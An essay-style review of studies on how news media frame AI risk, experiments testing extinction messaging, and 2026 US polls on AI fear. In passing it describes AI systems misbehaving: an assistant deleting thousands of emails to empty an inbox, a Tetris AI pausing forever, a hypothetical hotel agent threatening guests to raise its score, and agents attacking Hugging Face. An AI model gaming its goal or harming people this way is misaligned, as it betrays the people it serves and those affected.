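Allaham and colleagues define existential risk in two different ways. In one part of the paper, they define it as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But the instructions they gave GPT-4o, which are printed in the paper, define "existential threats" as risks of unequal access to AI, with a focus on "fairness, accountability, and transparency". This is almost word for word their definition of ethical risks.

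This looks like a copying mistake, and it may exist only in the printed version. If GPT-4o did receive those instructions, it seems to have relied on the label rather than the definition, since it caught 36 of the 38 harms the human coders had called existential. But it also put about twelve other harms in the category, and the paper doesn't report whether these were about unfairness. If GPT-4o made the same errors throughout the collection, the true share of articles on existential risk is probably closer to 6% than 7%.

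Other categories mix the subjects by design. Content safety includes both nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift and instructions for biological weapons, so the 8.3% figure doesn't show how much of that category concerns mass casualties. Loss of control is split between two categories. One article warned that AI might invent financial products too complex for anyone to control, and the researchers filed it under societal risks, along with job losses.

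*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by the same three researchers, compares outlets in six countries using a different scheme. It applies seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications, to 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The articles come from the same database and period as those in the 27-country study, so the two samples probably overlap a good deal and can't serve as independent checks on each other.

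Adding up the figures for the six countries gives these shares:

| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% |
| Misinformation | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% |

The two studies' coverage figures, 19% for safety and 7% for existential risk, are hard to compare because the safety category covers much more than AI that pursues its own goals. It also includes software that works badly and decisions that nobody can explain. An assistant that files an invoice in the wrong folder would count alongside one that deletes 4,000 emails to empty an inbox, although only the second is misaligned.

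GPT-4o matched the human coders much better with seven categories than it had in the 27-country study. It scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Part of the improvement probably came from using broad categories, which left fewer distinctions to get wrong. A researcher who wants to separate misalignment from ordinary malfunction may have to accept more mistakes or pay people to read more of the articles.

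The national figures need similar caution. South African outlets wrote the most about socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 45% of articles, while British ones put slightly more emphasis on misuse. But the South African sample has only 206 articles, and 148 of them come from one site, the Daily Maverick.

### Left, right and "woke AI"

For the United States, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

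| Category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

On these figures, conservative outlets are more worried about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they have different victims in mind. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots trained on Wikipedia favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a woman eight months pregnant whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A law that made developers correct for racial bias would be a remedy for the discrimination that left-leaning outlets described,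 but it could well cause the kind that right-leaning outlets complained about.

Concerns about "woke AI" also appear in the misuse category. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government could use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones warned that people could use it to spread far-right conspiracy theories. Both warnings fit the definition of misuse but have little to do with the hackers and weapons Anthropic was concerned about when it restricted Claude Fable 5.

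The two sides also meant different things by safety. Articles from left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose guardrails anyone could break, while those from right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. This agrees with the 27-country study, in which existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. That gap is small, and the articles were published no later than October 2024, before the political divide in fear of AI.

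The right-leaning American sample is also odd. More than half of its roughly 460 articles come from Hot Air, a conservative blog, and NewsBusters, a site devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media and therefore likely to report bias in chatbots too. Five sites supplied nearly all the articles, and Fox News was not one of them.

Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, studied how Fox News has talked about AI risk since ChatGPT came out. Hansen found three main patterns: the coverage presents China as the source of the danger to America, accuses the left of pushing its ideology through AI, and makes each person responsible for coping with the risk. Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

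None of these three patterns requires a misaligned system. In the first two, AI does what a hostile government or a political opponent wants. The third resembles the videos that teach viewers to spot a deepfake, because it leaves the people at risk to protect themselves. Hansen writes openly as a critic who wants AI to serve human flourishing, and a more sympathetic analyst might have called the first pattern ordinary concern about national security. Because the patterns are drawn from what Fox broadcasts, they aren't evidence of what its viewers believe.

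Fox viewers have also heard about extinction. According to The Daily Wire, Fox presenter Bret Baier interviewed Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Coxon said that an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate, which is close to the opposite of what a viewer worried about China would want.

Some conservatives warn about "woke AI" instead of extinction. The Western Journal reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the real danger was George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. He described AI that lies and rewrites history to suit whoever is in power.

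Others combine the two. The headline of AM 570 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning* quotes Elon Musk saying that such an AI "may choose to end humanity". The conservative radio station's item also quotes him at length on identity politics. Musk has argued elsewhere that a model trained to treat misgendering someone as the worst possible outcome might decide that the safest world is one without people. This combines a complaint about political bias with an argument about misalignment that has the same structure as the story of the emptied inbox.

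An article like this would be hard to classify under either scheme. GPT-4o gave each harm exactly one label, so the result would depend on the summary. "Woke AI may treat people unfairly" would go under discrimination, and "AI may end humanity" under existential risk or safety. If one sentence contained both, the count would omit one of them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a rival scheme for AI news with a category for "balanced risks" beside existential and immediate ones. That category might at least record that a journalist had combined the two.

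### What changed on LessWrong

The people who developed the idea of AI takeover were shifting some of their attention to more tangible dangers, such as malicious software, during the same period. The study of LessWrong covers 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. The share mainly about tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5%, though most posts were still about abstract ones, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

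When the researchers excluded the posts where their program's confidence was lowest, they still found a moderate shift after ChatGPT's release and a smaller one after GPT-4's in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds of danger, so the community had not split into two camps.

The size of the shift is less certain than it appears from these figures. The program compared each post with 32 example sentences for each kind of danger, and its labels matched those of human readers on 34 of 40 test posts. One example of tangible danger described people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. Posts from before the release could hardly mention ChatGPT, so later posts might have matched that sentence better just because they named it. Running the program again with every product name removed would show how much this affected the results.

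The change made LessWrong's discussion of AI more like press coverage, where misuse is one of the largest subjects. The discussion did not become much more relevant to Maria, the illustrator, because the tangible dangers it covered were mostly hackers and terrorists, not unpaid artists or biased software.

### The charge of distraction

Many people who work on AI ethics think extinction gets too much attention, however much of the news it takes up. In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies.

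*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. In the paper's version, it does this by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

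They question whether talk of extinction causes these things. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Even if frightening talk attracted money, some of it could pay for work on present problems. They also point out that academics and politicians, as well as executives, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

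Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't neutral. Its objection to the claim about investment is fair, but a lack of evidence that talk of doom attracts investors doesn't show that it has no such effect. A list of signatories also doesn't show whom ministers consult when they write a law.

The critics are still making the argument. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a May 2026 episode of their podcast, attacks a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders has also warned repeatedly that AI will destroy jobs, which makes him an awkward example of someone distracted from present harms.

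*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarmist talk shifts authority from democratic debate to industry insiders. Its examples include a headline about researchers' warning that AI could "kill all humans". This criticism could be right even if talk of extinction took no attention away from other issues. Much of the coverage of Coxon did rest on what he and his former colleagues believed, which few readers could check.

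*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes both camps, arguing that neither the fear of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI could do in poorer countries. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example. In the 27-country study, African outlets gave existential risk the least attention of any region and societal risks the most, although the sample included only English-language articles.

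### Testing whether extinction distracts readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

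Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each of several possible effects, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower than participants who had read nothing.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of predictions, and some would likely appear significant by chance, so they used a stricter standard for significance. An asterisk marks the results that met it.

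| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce other concerns, and in February they slightly increased them. Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard. The drop did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger, so it was probably due to chance.

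In every group in the June experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equally serious if they happened. Human extinction ought to seem far more serious than biased software, so some of them may have had a milder disaster in mind.

Both sides of the dispute could learn from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed it but objected to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". The phrase makes the finding a little more credible, because it suggests she did not want to defend the safety camp. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she summarized the finding modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

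The experiment's design justifies her caution. Participants could give every danger a high score, but a newspaper has only one front page and a reader has perhaps ten minutes. The experiment compared people who read headlines about extinction with people who read nothing, so it didn't test what happens when those headlines replace a story about biased hiring software, as they might in real life. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a year of newsletters or a week like the one after Coxon resigned.

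*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to research money, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister who worries equally about both dangers, for example, still has to decide which bill to introduce first.

The methods used to study the press could help with at least part of this. Researchers could count articles on bias, privacy and working conditions in a fixed set of outlets in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation. If those articles became rarer while overall AI coverage grew, the critics would have evidence that stories about extinction crowd others out of the news, even though readers can worry about both.

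## What experiments show about articles, videos and slogans

In the experiments on distraction, people who read headlines about extinction came to see AI as more capable of causing it. Several other studies found that reading about extinction made people more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues, in a separate test from their study of Google searches, looked at which messages get people to act and concluded that extinction is the weakest theme a campaign could choose. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

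### A contest between 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They had written three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random, so a typical person saw each message about three times.

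Messages about jobs did best. Those about children were also highly effective, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method makes people choose, so they can't give everything a high score, but some theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Every group received messages, so the test can't show whether the extinction messages worked better than no message, or whether the jobs messages would have got anyone to sign anything. The researchers' own focus groups raise some doubt about the jobs messages. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought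 it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. One message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, lowered the average score for mental health. Without it, the score rises to zero, meaning people picked the theme's remaining messages as the best about as often as the worst. A different set of extinction messages might have scored higher too.

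### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding on to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore get people's attention but not persuade them.

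People are also bad at imagining exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fifth square needs only 16 grains, but the 21st needs more than a million. The abilities of AI that improves itself could follow a similar curve. If so, a forecast of superintelligence within a few years would sound absurd to people who expect steady progress.

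The last reason is that people struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own lives, and they remember and engage with information more easily when they can make that connection. A parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films give people some images of one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these images make the danger seem like fiction.

The paper acknowledges that applying these theories to AI is "inferential", because there was no direct experimental evidence. It also discusses a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and accepts that the film affected public opinion and policy. It argues that nuclear war was not abstract to people who knew about Hiroshima and remembered the Second World War. This supports the argument about personal reference but weakens the one about death, since viewers were evidently able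 to think about dying once the danger seemed real.

### Articles that did raise concern

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran one of the more useful tests of the argument about death. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. One focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

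The frightening article raised readers' estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article also raised support the most for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were slightly more willing than the control group to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks.

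The frightening article should have done worse if reminders of death mainly made people dismiss the subject. Its readers found it less credible, possibly out of defensiveness, but the fear it caused outweighed this. A commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some other difference between the texts might explain the results. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect" and advises caution.

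A larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, tested more ordinary worries. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group of 1,330 saw only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on areas such as jobs, health care and education by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them (0.40 points). The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits had no clear effect on it.

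The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no equivalent rule for the control group. The two article groups, with 829 and 877 people, were much smaller than the control group, so the readers who remained may have been unusually patient. The result applies more to people who finish an article than to those who glance at it.

Slogans may have less effect. In a 2021 study, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message.

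### How the question changes the answer

The most striking results come from a very small study, Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson recruited 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, and gave each one of four short texts. One described experts' fears, one explained how AI can follow a goal too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation.

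Wilson concludes that public concern is easy to influence, but the study's question made that result likely. Wilson asked participants whether the reading had changed their minds, and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned". Participants could easily guess which answer Wilson hoped for, and some may have given it to be polite. The study also had no comparison group that read something unrelated.

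*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports surveys by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, saw one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

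One of the 11 arguments was a dummy, supposedly about a threat to humanity but actually about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, so how compelling they find an argument is a poor guide to whether it persuaded them. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. A warning that works in an experiment might therefore have little effect online, where a reply often appears just below it.

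The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran earlier tests in April 2023. It showed each of seven articles or videos to 50 Americans and measured their concern before and after on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 1.5 points for items from The Economist and CNN, 0.9 for a Fox News article and 0.7 for a Fox News video. This may be because people find outlets they trust more persuasive, as the Observatory suggested, but the items also differed in content.

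The Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a post about the Observatory's first study, warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Fox News might have done much better with its own viewers.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human goals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken at the beginning and end of the evening.

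About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) gave the same answer both times. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by 12 percentage points on average, and none lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

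This audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave an average answer of 16.2%. People who choose to attend a talk about why everyone might die are probably more worried than most, or at least more curious. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the change among the 89 who answered both overstates the talk's effect.

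The newcomers' change is still interesting, since they started with about the same views as the others. But without a comparison group, it's impossible to separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room full of worried people.

### Death, doubling and daily life

The experiments give little support to the idea that people can't face messages about extinction. Johanna's frightening article worked, and so did the headlines in the distraction experiments. The idea also doesn't easily explain Trippenbach and colleagues' own ranking, in which messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both are about death.

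But people could avoid an alarming article before they start reading it. Researchers pay participants to read to the end, whereas someone who gets an email with an alarming title can delete it. Events in autumn 2026 are better evidence on this point, because Coxon's warning could hardly have stayed in the news for weeks if everyone had avoided it.

Awareness had been growing for some time. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans include AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century:

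| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory calls this a rough measure and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The rise is more informative, because the question doesn't mention AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk. The share has more than doubled since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. The Observatory thinks that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue agents may have caused the latest increase, but its survey can't test this.

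None of these studies tested whether a poor grasp of exponential growth makes people dismiss the danger. AI Impacts found that an argument about the speed of AI progress was one of the more effective at raising estimates, which is mild evidence against the idea. Warnings also don't need to involve explosive growth. Of Wilson's four texts, the story about gradually losing control had the largest reported effect, though the differences could be due to chance. To test the idea directly, researchers could teach half the participants the chessboard story, then check whether they take a forecast of self-improving AI more seriously than the other half.

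The argument about personal reference is stronger, but other research complicates it. In October 2025, *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans and found that 43% worried more about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% worried more about themselves. People can evidently worry about something they don't expect to affect them much.

Making a message personal doesn't always help either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters about climate change written as if from the future. A letter from the reader's own future child had no meaningfully greater impact than one from a stranger. The result may not apply to messages about AI takeover, which is less familiar than climate change.

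Some people also connect AI risk to their own lives without needing a message tailored to them, such as one about their children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home after taking her children to school when she saw AI insiders' warnings of extinction and stopped walking. Kinder isn't a typical parent, though, because she has studied AI's effects on work.

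Focus groups in summer 2026 suggest that people may need an example more than a personal connection. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

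The attack had nothing to do with the participants' own lives, which suggests that a real case can make the danger believable without making it personal. The result also fits AI Impacts' finding that the argument from expert opinion was the worst of 11 at raising estimates, even though much coverage of Coxon and many popular videos rely on that argument. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Reactions might have improved because of those changes, or because the August participants were different people.

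### Worry, rules and signatures

Trippenbach and colleagues claim that fear of extinction doesn't mobilise people, and they could reply that they never denied people can be frightened. In an earlier survey, 26% of people disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common theme in their reasons, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change.

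People who expect a catastrophe may still give it a low priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Coxon resigned three months later, so the second figure may have changed.

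The best evidence on action comes from a study of jobs, the theme that did best in the contest. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some to read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, while a control group read nothing. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group.

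But it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The gap is partly due to the survey's design, since people got the link at the end and had to click through to another website, but real campaigns lose people in the same way. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

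Voters support fines over an out-of-control AI system about as much as fines over harm to a child. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. 70% of voters wanted major fines for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to die by suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. In the comparison of messages, however, existential risk came far behind children.

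In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported measures such as federal tests and an emergency "kill switch" whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for a particular law might therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity.

The table shows how little the studies' outcomes have in common.

| Study | Comparison group | What it measured | Main result | Later follow-up |
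|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None; messages competed | Which message would most encourage action | Jobs best, existential risk worst | No |
| Johanna | No article | Perceived risk, support for rules | Fear raised perceived risk most | No |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Definition of AI only | Expectations of AI, support for rules | Risks article had twice the effect of benefits article on expectations | No |
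| Wilson | None | People's own account of how they had changed | 79% more concerned | No |
| AI Impacts | Dummy argument | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up about 1.3% | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | None | Concern from 0 to 10 | Up 0.7 to 1.5 points | No |
| Kestin and Soares | None | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 6 points | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | No statement | Support for intervention, petitions | Pessimism raised support, not signing | Yes; effect on policy views gone |

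All but one of these studies measured people's views only around the time they read or heard the message. None of them tested whether getting a message every day or week, as newsletter subscribers do, builds up a lasting effect or makes each new warning easier to ignore.

### Researchers with a cause

Many of these researchers want the public to worry about AI. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the study and the book. Wilson hopes to build a mass movement, and the Existential Risk Observatory exists to spread awareness of the danger. They may all be honest, but campaigners choose which messages to test and which results to emphasise. Wilson did print all four texts in full, so a sceptic could repeat the study with a control group.

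The choice of material can matter as much as the method. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research published a survey of 6,594 people that also tested scripts for political adverts. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), one script said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. A response to that script would show that an alarming claim can move voters, but not that an accurate one would. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, has an interest in discrediting the survey, but its objection to the number is fair.

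Engagious also tested an optimistic script and reported that it contained many weak arguments, such as miraculous claims about health and the economy. Someone who believed in rapid AI progress would probably have written a stronger script. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking each side to supply its best message, then having a neutral group run the test and publish every result.

### A question about alignment

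None of these studies tested whether people understood alignment. AI Impacts asked "Do you understand this argument?", but people who misunderstand an argument often think they understand it. Battiston and colleagues offered a small payment for correct answers to factual questions, including one about how chatbots work. Only 24% of the control group chose the correct answer, prediction, from three options, when about a third would have done so by guessing.

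Of the four texts, Wilson's on literal goals came closest to teaching alignment. It described an AI trained to avoid losing at Tetris that learned to pause the game forever. This text also raised concern the least, though again the differences could be due to chance. Although it explained the problem best, a campaigner who judged the texts only by how much they worried people would drop it.

A test of understanding could use a new example, so that people couldn't just repeat what they had read:

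*A hotel tells an AI agent to get its score on a review website as high as possible. The agent finds guests who left bad reviews and threatens them until they delete what they wrote. Why did it do this, and would a more intelligent agent be less likely to?*

People would answer in their own words, and their answers would reveal different threat models.

| Possible answer | What the person has in mind |
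|---|---|
| "Somebody hacked it." | Misuse |
| "It was a glitch. A cleverer one wouldn't make that mistake." | An ordinary malfunction |
| "It became conscious and turned on people." | A robot from a film |
| "It was told to raise the score, not to make guests happy. A cleverer one might just cheat better." | Misalignment |

Some answers would be harder to mark. Someone might say that a more intelligent agent would realise the hotel didn't want its guests threatened, which is close to the objection Kestin raised at Harvard. That answer would show understanding if the person also saw that an agent can know what people want without acting on it.

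Researchers could randomly assign people to read an article about alignment or one on another subject, then ask them the question a month later. Two people could sort the answers without knowing who had read which article. If readers of the alignment article were more worried than the others but no better at explaining what the agent had done, the article would have made them more afraid without teaching them the idea behind the fear.

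## What polls show about the dangers people have in mind

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, several pollsters asked Americans how worried they were about AI, and some asked whether it could end humanity. No pollster seems to have asked the public why the hotel's AI agent threatened its guests.

On 16 September, Politico published one of these polls, in which the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% thought the risk significant and 26% thought it moderate, a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

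CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers worry about AI models that act on their own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The polling company YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and about AI ending humanity for *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

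| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| YouGov, with The Economist | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
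| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov | September | AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |

A poll's wording affects who counts as worried. Evan Hubinger's estimate was a chance of more than 10% within a decade. He could reasonably have called that a moderate or significant risk, and Politico would then have counted him among its 63%. But someone who put the chance at 10% or 15% would not have been among the 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

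The 17% of American adults who told Politico's pollsters that destruction was almost certain went much further than Hubinger. Some may really believe it, but others may have picked the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI, since a survey answer has no consequences for them.

People agreed more about what to do. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause because AI is already good enough, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac University offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. About eight in ten told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving lorry could favour restrictions in all three polls without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

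In its poll, Politico also asked Americans about the claim that talk of doom is marketing. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought these leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### How far fear rose

To find out whether a week of alarming AI news made people more afraid, pollsters have to repeat a question they asked before that week. Our World in Data, a research site that tracks long-term trends, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare.

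In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, the figure was 53%. Opinion on this question therefore worsened well before Coxon resigned and barely changed afterwards. But the question is about daily life, and someone newly terrified of superintelligence might still find ChatGPT useful for writing emails.

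YouGov's question about the end of humanity is closer to Coxon's warning. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and slipped to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, their 19-point rise alone would add nearly five points to the national figure.

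The rise was probably not steady. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives in 2023. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that any technology would do so. AI is a technology, so if people answered consistently, no more than 41% were concerned about AI in particular at that time. People aren't always consistent, but these figures suggest that much of the increase among liberals came after March.

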